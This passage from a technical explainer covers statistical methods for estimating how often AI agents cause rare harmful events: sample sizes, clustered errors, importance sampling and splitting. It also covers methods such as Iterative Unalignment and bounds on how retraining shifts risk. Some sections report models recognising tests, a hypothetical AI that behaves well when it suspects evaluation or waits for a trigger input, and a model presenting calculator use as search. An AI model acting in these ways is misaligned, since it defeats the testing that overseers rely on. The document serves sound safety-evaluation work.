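After 1,000 clean runs, the upper bound is 0.003, which is well above the server agent's actual probability. The server agent has a 17 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a bad event, and an agent ten times safer has an 84 percent chance. A tester who initially thought the two agents were equally likely to be the one under test would still assign a 17 percent probability to the server agent after seeing no bad runs. Ruling out the server agent's rate with 95 percent confidence takes 1,713 clean runs, and about a quarter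 of the time, even the safer agent would have a bad run within that number.

### Which runs to sample

The estimate is unbiased only for the distribution that the runs come from. Suppose that one in a hundred user requests to the server agent has wording that can lead to the deletion of uncopied data. The event probability is 0.175 on those requests and zero on all others, so the average is still 0.00175. If requests with the dangerous wording make up half of the test, the testers will get an estimate of about 0.0875. They can correct this by weighting the results for each type of request by its share of real use, which gives 0.00175 again. To do so, they need to know those shares, usually from records of real use.

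*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI. On prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave, 21 percent of GPT-5.4's responses in the harassment category were unsafe. In ordinary ChatGPT use, the rate was 63 per 100,000 responses, about 330 times lower. Both figures are useful, but only the second estimates how often users will see unsafe responses of this kind.

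The runs must also vary randomly in the same way as in real use. If real backups sometimes fail silently but those on the test machine never do, the estimate will converge to too low a probability. If testers reset all the random number generators to the same seed before every run, all n runs will be identical.

Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose each token. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the most likely token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise, because this changes the behaviour that testers are trying to measure. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, show that it can also fail to remove the noise. They ran coding agents ten times in each of several configurations on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. One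 agent solved 31.4 percent of the tasks at temperature 1 but 20.4 percent at temperature 0, where its score still varied between 18.2 and 21.4 percent. Results can vary at temperature 0 because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change a token, and everything after it may then change too. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words, and only one run solved the task.

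### Many runs on few tasks

Repeated runs on the same request are not independent samples of what users will ask. Suppose testers choose 50 of the server agent's requests at random and run each 1,000 times. There is a 61 percent chance that none of the 50 has the dangerous wording, in which case all 50,000 runs will be clean. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.00006 when applied to the runs, which is 29 times too low. When applied to the requests, it shows only that at most about 6 percent of them are dangerous.

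If V is the variance of the event probability between requests, W the average variance between runs on the same request, m the number of requests and K the number of runs on each, the standard error is

√((V + W/K) / m).

More runs per request reduce only the second term. For the server agent, V is about 0.00030 and W about 0.00144, so 50,000 runs can give very different precision depending on how many go to each request.

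| Requests | Runs on each | Standard error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.00247 | 141% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.00030 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.00019 | 11% |

In a real test nobody knows V and W in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which start from the usual variance and add a term for every pair of results in the same group:

SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) × Σ (Bᵢ − p̂)(Bⱼ − p̂)

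The sum covers all ordered pairs of different results from the same group. If results in a group tend to agree, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests language-model agents for illegal behaviour under EU law, uses 600 requests that are variations on 60 originals. It averages ten trials of each request, then clusters the 600 averages by original request.

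Clustering does not help when the sample contains no bad runs, because every term in the formula is zero. Bowyer and colleagues also found that clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model that allowed for differences between groups gave the right coverage.

Whether to cluster depends on what the testers want to estimate. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Running each of the 50 requests 1,000 times gives a precise estimate for those requests. A claim about deployment covers the wider population, so it requires the larger error that clustering gives.

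Official guidance does not yet cover all of this. NIST's January 2026 draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, applies to agents as well as language models and, according to ExecutiveGov, calls for evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. This guide advises evaluators to match the conditions of real use as far as is practical, and to weigh the number of test items and trials against cost. It does not cover agents, the interpretation of results or "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, as an event probability does.

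### When to stop, and how many events to test

The formulas above assume that testers fix the number of runs in advance. If they stop at the first bad run and report one divided by the number of runs, their average estimate for the server agent will be

−p ln(p) / (1 − p) ≈ 0.011,

more than six times the true probability. An early bad run produces a very high estimate, and no later good runs bring it down. Testers who want to stop after a fixed number of bad runs r, with r at least 2, can use (r − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs it took. This estimate is unbiased.

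Stopping at a good result causes the opposite error. The server agent has a 17 percent chance of passing a test that requires 1,000 clean runs. If its developers run the test up to four times and report only a pass, the same agent has a 53 percent chance of passing.

Testing many events raises a similar problem. If testers compute separate 95 percent intervals for 20 events, and the errors are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one interval misses its true probability. Dividing the permitted 5 percent error rate by 20 corrects for this, by the union bound. The rule of three then becomes a rule of six, because the natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so covering 20 events instead of one takes only twice as many clean runs to reach the same upper bound.

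Williams and colleagues used the union bound to estimate how common a kind of misbehaviour could be if nobody had yet described it. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that their audit would find any that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled responses. Keeping the total chance of a miss to 5 percent allows each kind a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires an expected count of 20, or about 2.9 per 100,000 responses. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's production traffic. If the audit was as sensitive as they assumed, this supports the claim that none was more common than that rate. The software library *evalci* (2026) automates intervals, significance tests and corrections for comparing many models.

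### Detecting that a safeguard worked

Suppose that a safeguard halves the server agent's event probability, from p₁ = 0.00175 to p₂ = 0.00087. Testers want an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, with at most a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist. If they run each version separately, the number of runs they need for each is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

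which is about 27,000, or 54,000 in total. They would expect 47 bad runs without the safeguard and 24 with it. For any rare event, detecting a halving takes about 47/p₁ runs of each version.

Even when bad events are fairly common, comparing their rates takes more runs than most tests have. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. A run failed if it broke the task's rules on data or delivered code that could not be scored. With one language model, 12 of 156 runs failed, compared with 6 of 156 with another. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.22), and reliably detecting it would take about 570 runs with each model. In their main study, the number of rule-breaking runs ranged from none to five out of 52 across six combinations of agent and model. Even if the other four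 combinations are ignored, a difference at least as large as the one between these two extremes would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time.

Testing both versions on the same tasks can reduce the noise. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each task, because tasks that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If a safeguard acts only at the moment of deletion, testers can get a more precise comparison by running the original agent until it is about to delete uncopied data and then checking whether the safeguard stops it. From 27,000 such runs, with about 47 attempted deletions, they might estimate that the safeguard blocks between 36 and 64 percent of them. Separate runs of the two versions, 27,000 each, would typically give a range of 18 to 70 percent. Testers have to continue each run to its end after a block, because the agent may try again. This method doesn't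 work if the safeguard changes what the agent does earlier in the run.

### From one run to a deployment

A small probability per run can become a large one over a deployment. If N runs are independent and each has event probability p, the probability of at least one bad run is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Over 1,000 runs of the server agent, the probability of at least one bad run is about 83 percent. The formula assumes that p is the same for every run and that runs are independent given p. Suppose instead that each deployment has a single user who sends the same request 1,000 times, and that one user in a hundred uses the dangerous wording. The average probability per run is still 0.00175 and the expected number of bad runs per deployment is still 1.75, but only 1 percent of deployments have any bad runs, and those have about 175 each.

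Even if testers don't know how runs depend on each other, the union bound guarantees that the deployment probability is at most Np. This is useless for the server agent, where Np exceeds 1, but for 1,000 runs with p = 0.00001 the bound is 1 percent.

Testing an agent without seeing a bad event is weak evidence that a deployment of the same length will also avoid one. If n test runs produce no bad events, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the per-run probability is about 3/n, by the rule of three. At that probability, the chance of at least one bad event in the next n runs is about 95 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a bad event during deployment is below 5 percent, testers need about 58 times as many test runs as the deployment will have, all without a bad event. A deployment of 1,000 runs would require about 58,000 test runs.

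When people keep only the best-scoring of several runs, the probability of the bad event on a typical run can be a poor guide to its probability on the run they use. In the main study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, ten of 312 runs (about 3 percent) broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. If someone drew ten of the 312 runs at random and kept the best-scoring one, the chance that it had broken the rules would be at least 20 percent.

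### Test rates and deployment rates

More runs shrink the standard error but don't remove differences between the test and real use. Williams and colleagues measured those differences for several OpenAI models. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. A model judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses and, after release, in real conversations with the new model.

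The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the later rates. Among comparable categories whose rate had changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming every rate would stay at the previous model's level. The same judge measured both the forecast and the outcome, so their agreement is not evidence that the judge was right.

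The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which a tester who looked only at sampling error would have missed. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

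An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 percent of test runs and never misbehaves in those, its measured event probability will be a hundredth of the real one. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests. It classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real use. The tests are therefore recognisable, but this doesn't show that the agent noticed during the run or changed its behaviour. The agent's own reasoning is more direct evidence that it noticed. The agent mentioned being under evaluation there in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs on two groups of alignment tests and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. For simulated deployments, all the measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

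These forecasts cover one response at a time. An agent that edits files and sends requests needs to be tested in a simulated environment that responds to its actions, because letting an untested agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools that coding agents call. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool calls, a model asked to pick out the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance. Without that information, it chose the simulated run 11.6 percent of the time.

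Even a perfectly realistic simulation can miss a rare event if it is too small. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10 percent.

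## Estimating events too rare to observe

Ordinary sampling needs about a hundred bad runs to estimate an event's probability with a relative error of 10 percent. If the probability is one in a billion, that takes about 100 billion runs, which is more than any developer can do. Testers can use far fewer runs if they make the event common and then correct the estimate for that change.

### Importance sampling

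Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the base policy, and Q(τ) its probability under some other distribution, called the proposal. The event probability p is a sum over trajectories, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q(τ) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ P(τ) × B(τ) = Σ Q(τ) × [P(τ) / Q(τ)] × B(τ)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from Q. Testers can therefore draw n runs from the proposal, give each one the weight w(τ) = P(τ) / Q(τ), and compute

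p̂ = [w(τ₁)B(τ₁) + w(τ₂)B(τ₂) + … + w(τₙ)B(τₙ)] / n.

This method is called importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased if the proposal gives some probability to every bad run that the base policy could produce.

The weights are easy to compute when the proposal is another policy acting in the same environment. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, point out that P(τ) and Q(τ) then contain the same start and transition probabilities, which cancel. Only the action probabilities remain:

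w(τ) = [π(a₀ | s₀) / q(a₀ | s₀)] × [π(a₁ | s₁) / q(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Testers therefore don't need to know the environment's probabilities, but they need a safe place to run the proposal because it will often cause the bad event.

Suppose the proposal swaps the server agent's probabilities of deleting and backing up. At each step, the agent now deletes with probability 0.5, backs up with probability 0.001 and still waits with probability 0.499.

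| Bad run | Probability under base policy | Probability under proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete | 0.001000 | 0.5000 | 0.002 |
| wait, delete | 0.000499 | 0.2495 | 0.002 |
| wait, wait, delete | 0.000249 | 0.1245 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.001748 | 0.8740 | |

The estimate is 0.002 times the share of runs that are bad. That share averages 0.874, so the estimate averages 0.001748. With 15 runs, about 13 of them bad, the relative error is 10 percent. Ordinary sampling needs 57,100 runs for the same precision.

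The best possible proposal would produce only bad runs, in the same proportions as the base policy. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. When each action has a fixed result, Corso and colleagues calculate this proposal's probability for an action by multiplying the base policy's probability of the action by the event probability after it, then dividing by the event probability before it. At its first step, the server agent's ideal proposal would delete with probability 0.57, wait with probability 0.43 and never back up. But these numbers come from the backward recursion, which already gives p without sampling. Practical methods have to search for a good proposal without knowing p.

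### Coverage

Suppose the testers choose a proposal that never waits and that deletes or backs up with equal probability. It cannot produce the two bad runs that begin with a wait. Half of its runs are bad, each with a weight of 0.002, so the estimate converges to 0.001, which is 43 percent too low. More runs would not correct the error, and the results would look reliable because the sample would contain many bad runs, all with the same weight.

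The problem is coverage, or how well a proposal samples all the ways the event can happen. Poor coverage can be as misleading as none. If the proposal waits with probability 0.001, deletes with probability 0.5 and otherwise backs up, it can produce all three bad runs and the estimate is unbiased. But "wait, delete" now has a weight of about 1, and "wait, wait, delete" a weight of about 498. In 95 percent of tests with 100 runs, neither run appears and the estimate is again about 0.001. In nearly all the other tests, one "wait, delete" raises the estimate to about 0.011, six times the true value. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent would take about 4.1 million runs, 71 times as many as ordinary sampling.

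A proposal can also lose coverage because the environment differs from what its designers expected. If one backup in ten fails silently, the event probability is 0.00185, but the proposal that needed only 15 runs almost never makes a backup. Only about one in 10,000 of its runs contains a deletion after a failed backup, so a test of 15 runs would still estimate the probability at about 0.00175.

Long runs make this harder because the weight is a product with one factor per step. Fifty factors of 1.1 multiply to about 117, and fifty factors of 0.9 to about 0.005, so a proposal that is slightly off at each step can still produce very unequal weights.

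### Splitting

Another method, splitting, keeps the original policy and breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Suppose the bad event is a robot arm tilting a container by more than 15 degrees. Testers can set intermediate levels at 5 and 10 degrees and use the identity

P(15°) = P(5°) × P(15° or 10° reached, given 5°) × P(15°, given 10°),

where the middle factor is simply the chance of getting from the first level to the second. They start many runs, save each one that reaches 5 degrees, and continue several independent copies from that point. They do the same at 10 degrees. If one run in a hundred gets from each level to the next, the event has a probability of one in a million, although the testers never had to wait for anything rarer than one in a hundred. Adaptive multilevel splitting chooses the levels automatically from the scores of the runs so far.

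The server agent's bad event has no such levels. B is 0 until the agent deletes the data and 1 afterwards, and an agent that has waited twice is no closer to deleting than it was at the start. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a language-model agent that deletes important data through some combination of tool calls. The ideal score would be the probability of the event given the run so far, but this is impractical to compute for a language model. Training a second model to predict this probability would require examples of the event, which the testers lack.

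Researchers have looked for usable scores in a language model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting to activations. The method samples from a distribution fitted to the activations rather than from the true one, so its estimates are unbiased only if the fit is right. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests several scores that measure progress toward an event whose probability ordinary sampling estimates at 9.1 in 100,000. The accuracy of the result depends on the choice of score. A score taken from the model's second layer gave 7.9 in 100,000, and one from the first layer gave 6.3, which is 30 percent too low.

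### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

In 2018, Uesato and colleagues developed an early method that works without levels. They varied only the starting conditions of the agent's runs, which were the shape of the track for the driving agent and the initial pose for the humanoid. Some starting conditions x have a much higher probability of failure, f(x), than others, and testing should concentrate on them.

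Uesato and colleagues proved that the best proposal Q samples each start x in proportion to P(x) × √f(x), where P(x) is the start's usual probability and f(x) is the probability that a run from it fails. This favors starts that are likely to fail, but less strongly than sampling in proportion to P(x) × f(x) would. Runs from x add P(x)² × f(x) / Q(x) to the average squared weight of the bad runs, and this choice of Q minimizes the total. The square root matters when failure is partly a matter of chance. If every start either always failed or never did, f and its square root would be the same, and the proposal would contain only failing starts.

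Suppose the server agent deletes uncopied data in 16.5 percent of runs for 1 percent of requests, and in 0.01 percent of runs for all other requests. The overall event probability is again 0.00175.

| Testers sample requests in proportion to | Dangerous requests in the test | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| their share of real use | 1% | 57,100 |
| share × √f | 29% | 6,300 |
| share × f | 94% | 57,100 |

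Sampling in proportion to f gives no gain over ordinary sampling. It tests the safer requests so rarely that a failure on one of them has more than a thousand times the weight of the other failures.

Testers don't know f and can't easily learn it from the finished agent, because it rarely fails. A typical humanoid agent in the study failed once in 110,000 runs, after training on roughly 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on failures by earlier versions of the agent, which were more frequent and already in the training records. The network also took as inputs the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. Multiplying f by a constant leaves the proposal unchanged, so the network's predictions can be far too high overall as long as the relative danger of different starts is right. The method therefore relies on the finished agent failing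 in much the same situations as the earlier versions.

The method needed 750 runs in the driving task to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability in 95 percent of tests, compared with 11,000 for ordinary sampling. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000. Uesato and colleagues measured the true probabilities separately, using 5 million ordinary runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, so these results are direct evidence that the proposals had good coverage.

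Finding a single failure was far easier than estimating how often failures happen, because a search can exploit one weakness repeatedly, while an estimate has to account for all of them. The search found a failure in a median of 5 runs in driving, compared with 1,000 under random sampling, and in 33 runs for the humanoid, compared with 110,000.

The method also helped to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank them. The version chosen with the learned predictor failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not improve steadily during training, so the last version was not necessarily the most reliable. In case the predictor is bad, testers can run both methods and use the ordinary estimate if random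 testing finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

Corso and colleagues learned a proposal distribution and sampled from it at every step. They tested this on a controller that balanced a pendulum against random pushes and failed about twice in 100,000 runs. They drew the pushes from the proposal. With 50,000 runs, ordinary sampling's estimate of the failure probability was off by about 100 percent on average.

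When the pushes could have any strength, the better of their two algorithms gave estimates 51 percent too low if it used a single proposal. That proposal tended to find only one of the two directions in which the pendulum could fall. Ten repetitions gave nearly the same wrong answer, so agreement between repeated tests is not evidence of good coverage of the possible failures. With two proposals, each specialised in one direction, and the average error fell to 10 percent. The algorithm still needed a score whose threshold it could raise gradually, and early trials with more complicated actions failed.

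### Iterative Unalignment

In September 2026, Yang and colleagues published a method for language models that needs neither levels nor examples of the event. It rests on a formula that splits the variance of the estimate into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p² / n) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

Here r is the probability of the event under the proposal, and D measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of bad runs. For each bad run, let u be its share of the event under the base policy and v its share under the proposal. D is the sum of u²/v over all bad runs, minus 1, and is zero when the shares match. The first term is large when the proposal rarely produces the event, and the second is large when it over-represents some bad runs relative to others.

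| Server agent's proposal | r | (1 − r) / r | D / r | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (ordinary sampling) | 0.00175 | 571 | 0 | 57,100 |
| Deletes with 0.5, waits with 0.499 | 0.874 | 0.14 | 0 | 15 |
| Deletes with 0.5, waits with 0.001 | 0.5005 | 1.0 | 40,745 | 4.1 million |

Iterative Unalignment builds its proposal by slightly changing the neural network parameters of the model under test. The changed model is still a language model, so it can shift its behaviour at every step in a coordinated way, and both models give exact probabilities for every token.

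The method defines the event separately from the signal that guides the search. The event B can be any yes-or-no function of the output. The signal is a smooth quantity that should rise as the event becomes more likely, and it is informative even on runs where the event does not occur. For example, if B is the appearance of a certain word, the signal can be the average log-probability that the model gives to that word.

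In each training cycle, the program samples a batch of outputs from the current proposal and adjusts the network to increase the signal, minus a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for all possible next tokens at every step. If the importance weights in the batch become too unequal, the program strengthens the penalty. In the main tests, training stops after 300 cycles. The testers then draw fresh outputs, judge them with B and reweight them. A poor signal makes the estimate less reliable but does not change the definition of the event.

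Yang and colleagues argue that the signal should cover too much rather than too little. If the bad event is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then issuing a destructive command, the signal might simply reward the command. For the server agent, a signal that rewards deletion at any step would also encourage harmless deletions after a backup. Those runs would waste samples, but B would assign them 0. A signal that rewards deletion only at the first step would miss the other two bad runs, and the penalty could not recover them.

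The check on the weights can't guarantee coverage either. It uses the ratio (Σw)² / (kΣw²) for the k bad runs in a batch, which is 1 when all the weights are equal. For the server proposal that waits with probability 0.001, a typical test of 100 runs gives a ratio of 1, although the ratio would be about 0.00005 with unlimited runs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that bad runs missing from the sample cannot affect the check.

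They tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion). Most events required a particular token to appear among the next 10, 30 or 50 after a fixed prompt such as "Once upon a time". The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. Other events required three words together, or a high score from a program that detects profanity.

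To check such small estimates, they needed reference values that did not depend on seeing the event. They ran the unchanged model about a million times and recorded the probability it gave the target token at each step until that token first appeared. They then summed these probabilities within each run and averaged the sums over all runs to estimate the probability of the event.

The same method works for the server agent. Each run contributes 0.001 for every step that begins with the data present and no backup, so a run in which the agent makes a backup first contributes 0.001, and one in which it waits for the first two steps contributes 0.003. The average is 0.001748, and 23 runs of the original agent give a relative error of 10 percent, even if the agent never deletes anything. The method works only when testers can recognise in advance the action that would complete the event.

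For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, Iterative Unalignment was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation used for training. With 10-token outputs, it took about four minutes of computing to get within a factor of ten of the true probability in 95 percent of tests, compared with nearly five days for ordinary sampling. With 50-token outputs, it took 37 minutes instead of about 25 days.

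The estimates are still rough. With 128 outputs per estimate, 95 percent of estimates for GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million were within about 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15, of the true probability. If the true probability were one in 100 million, an estimate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1.5 billion to one in 7 million. That may be enough to show that a risk is negligible or intolerable, but it is far too coarse to confirm that a safeguard has halved the risk.

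The gains were much smaller for the three-word events. For the rarest of these, with a probability of about one in 800,000, the method was 35 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. For a more common one, with a probability of 0.0026, it used 59 times as much computing as ordinary sampling, because training took more computing than it saved. The server agent's event, with a probability of 0.00175, would probably also be too common to justify the training.

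These tests differ in several ways from the failures that designers worry about. The prompt was fixed, the models were small, and no output was longer than 50 tokens or involved tools. Yang and colleagues also knew which token they were looking for, so a good signal was easy to write. It is much less obvious what signal would lead a model towards all the ways it might deceive its user. In a preliminary test, the error grew as the signal matched the event less closely. Gains were also generally smaller on Gemma-2, the larger model.

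### Randomness in outputs and inputs

Iterative Unalignment measures the risk from the model's random choices after one fixed prompt, but the probability of a bad event in deployment also depends on which prompts users send. If the server agent deletes uncopied data only after requests with the dangerous wording, a perfect estimate for any other request would be zero.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also study random outputs for a fixed prompt. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent.

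The judge's false alarms probably don't explain most of this increase, because when the same judge assessed another model, Olmo-3-7B, it flagged answers to only 17.9 percent of the questions.

To make harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues add a steering vector to the model's activations, calculated from the average difference between safe and unsafe examples. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, so that every later token contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, which limits how much the weights vary. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is imprecise for the rarest events, because 10,000 ordinary samples would include only about one harmful answer. The method also needs initial examples of the behaviour.

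Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, also keep the prompt fixed but do not train a proposal. Their program cuts an existing output at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result with a bias towards high scores. It repeats this at several strengths of that bias and combines the results. They used it to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read.

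When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, it estimated a probability of 6.0 in 10,000 for an event whose true probability was 6.2 in 10,000. It found no examples of the three events rarer than one in 100,000, despite using 38 percent more computing time than Iterative Unalignment. They used the same settings for every event, so tuning might improve these results.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study variation in the inputs instead. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the model always picks its most likely next token, and importance sampling over random inputs estimates how often it picks a particular token. All the randomness is therefore in the prompt. The driving and humanoid tests by Uesato and colleagues also sample dangerous inputs more often, but the rest of each run is also random.

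A deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate the probability of a behaviour on a small set of prompts and extrapolate to a much larger one. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one in a million chance of triggering the behaviour, the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 100,000 chance, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. If the trend continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would have about a one in 1,000 chance. The forecast would fail if a rare kind of prompt triggered the behaviour in a new way that left no trace in the smaller samples.

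These approaches can be combined. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so one prompt is a poor guide to the risk in deployment. They therefore estimated the probability for each question in a set, then used extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, to predict average and worst-case risk on new questions.

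### Estimating without finding a failure

Importance sampling still has to produce some bad runs. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research organisation, argues for methods that can estimate the probability of a bad event without producing one. The Center is particularly concerned about an AI system that intends harm but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Testers might never catch such a system. It would probably still occasionally mistake a test for real use, so its probability of causing a catastrophe during testing would be tiny but higher than a harmless system's. A method that could detect this difference would not need to find an actual mistake.

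The Center proposes to look for structure inside the network. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. This result depends heavily on independence, since the probability would be one in a hundred if the 20 features always appeared together.

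One version of the method describes the possible activations of the network's first layer with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, defined by averages and correlations. It then calculates the closest distribution of the same kind for each later layer, continuing through a second network that detects catastrophes. The last distribution gives the estimated probability. Reading the probability of a deletion from the server agent's policy is a much simpler case of the same idea, since it also gives an estimate without a deletion having to occur.

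The Center considers the layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer recomputes it and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but the method would treat them as independent coin tosses and estimate that they match half the time. Computing the exact probability of an arbitrary event in a network is also at least as hard as some famously intractable problems, so the Center hopes instead for estimates good enough to detect when a system would deliberately cause harm. When it described these methods, they had not yet done better than importance sampling in its experiments.

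Such an estimate would also apply only to inputs in the testers' distribution. A system might wait to cause harm until it receives one specific input, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve. If the testers don't know about that input and cannot generate it, the estimated probability could be close to zero for a system that is certain to cause harm.

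## How training can change the initial probability

The initial probability describes the base policy, but developers often continue training an agent after testing it. Let p be the initial probability of the bad event and p′ its probability after retraining, with the same environment and horizon. Developers can measure p′ by running the new agent, but detecting even a halving takes about 47/p runs of each version, so it helps to know in advance how far p′ can be from p.

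Let P(τ) be the probability of a trajectory under the base policy and P′(τ) its probability after retraining. As in importance sampling, the environment's factors cancel in the ratio w(τ) = P′(τ) / P(τ), which leaves only the action probabilities. If the base policy can produce every bad run that the new policy can, then

p′ = Σ P(τ) × w(τ) × B(τ) = p × (average weight of the base policy's bad runs).

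The average weight of all the base policy's runs is 1, so the event becomes more likely only if training gives bad runs an above-average weight. For language models trained on tasks with checkable answers, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) relates changes in safety to the same kind of covariance. If success and safety are independent, training for success leaves the average safety score unchanged. They are not independent for the server agent if it gets more reward by deleting the data without a backup.

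### Limiting the change in every action

Suppose that retraining makes no action more than α times as likely in any state. A run of T steps has T action probabilities, so its weight is at most α^T. The same limit holds for the average weight of the bad runs:

p′ ≤ α^T × p

If the server agent's deletion probability doubles to 0.002, and the agent backs up with probability 0.499 and waits with probability 0.499, then α is 2 and the bound is 8 × 0.00175, or 0.014. The true probability is 0.0035, because each bad run contains only one deletion, which became twice as likely, and any other steps are waits, whose probability did not change. The bound is higher because it allows for three doublings in every bad run.

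The worst policy with α = 2 deletes with probability 0.002, waits with probability 0.998 and never backs up. Its event probability is 0.0060, which is still below the bound because the bound treats the run "delete" as if it had three steps.

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, use this bound to limit an agent's risk before they train it. They run a safe base policy N times and count the k runs that break a rule. From these counts they compute ε, the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, with a much smaller probability β in place of 0.025. The guaranteed upper bound on the retrained agent's probability of breaking a rule is ε × α^T. During training, a program replaces the learner's action distribution at each step with the closest one that respects the limit α, so the guarantee also covers the training runs.

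Cloete and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazard. With β set to one in 10 million, about 10,000 runs of the base policy gave a bound of 0.009. Because the guarantee grows exponentially with the number of steps, they made the robot choose actions a tenth as often and cut the maximum run to 21 steps. Even so, the guarantee rose to 0.1 at α = 1.12 and reached 1, where it is useless, at about α = 1.25.

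Over that range, upper bounds from 1,000 test runs at each setting stayed near 0.025. If Cloete and colleagues used the same β for these tests, that corresponds to three or four violations per thousand runs. A large α permits dangerous changes but does not make them inevitable. A robot trained within the limit still had a tested bound of about 0.025 at α = 100. Another robot, which first learned to drive straight at the goal and had the limit imposed only afterwards, became much less safe at high α. At α = 100, its average path crossed the hazard.

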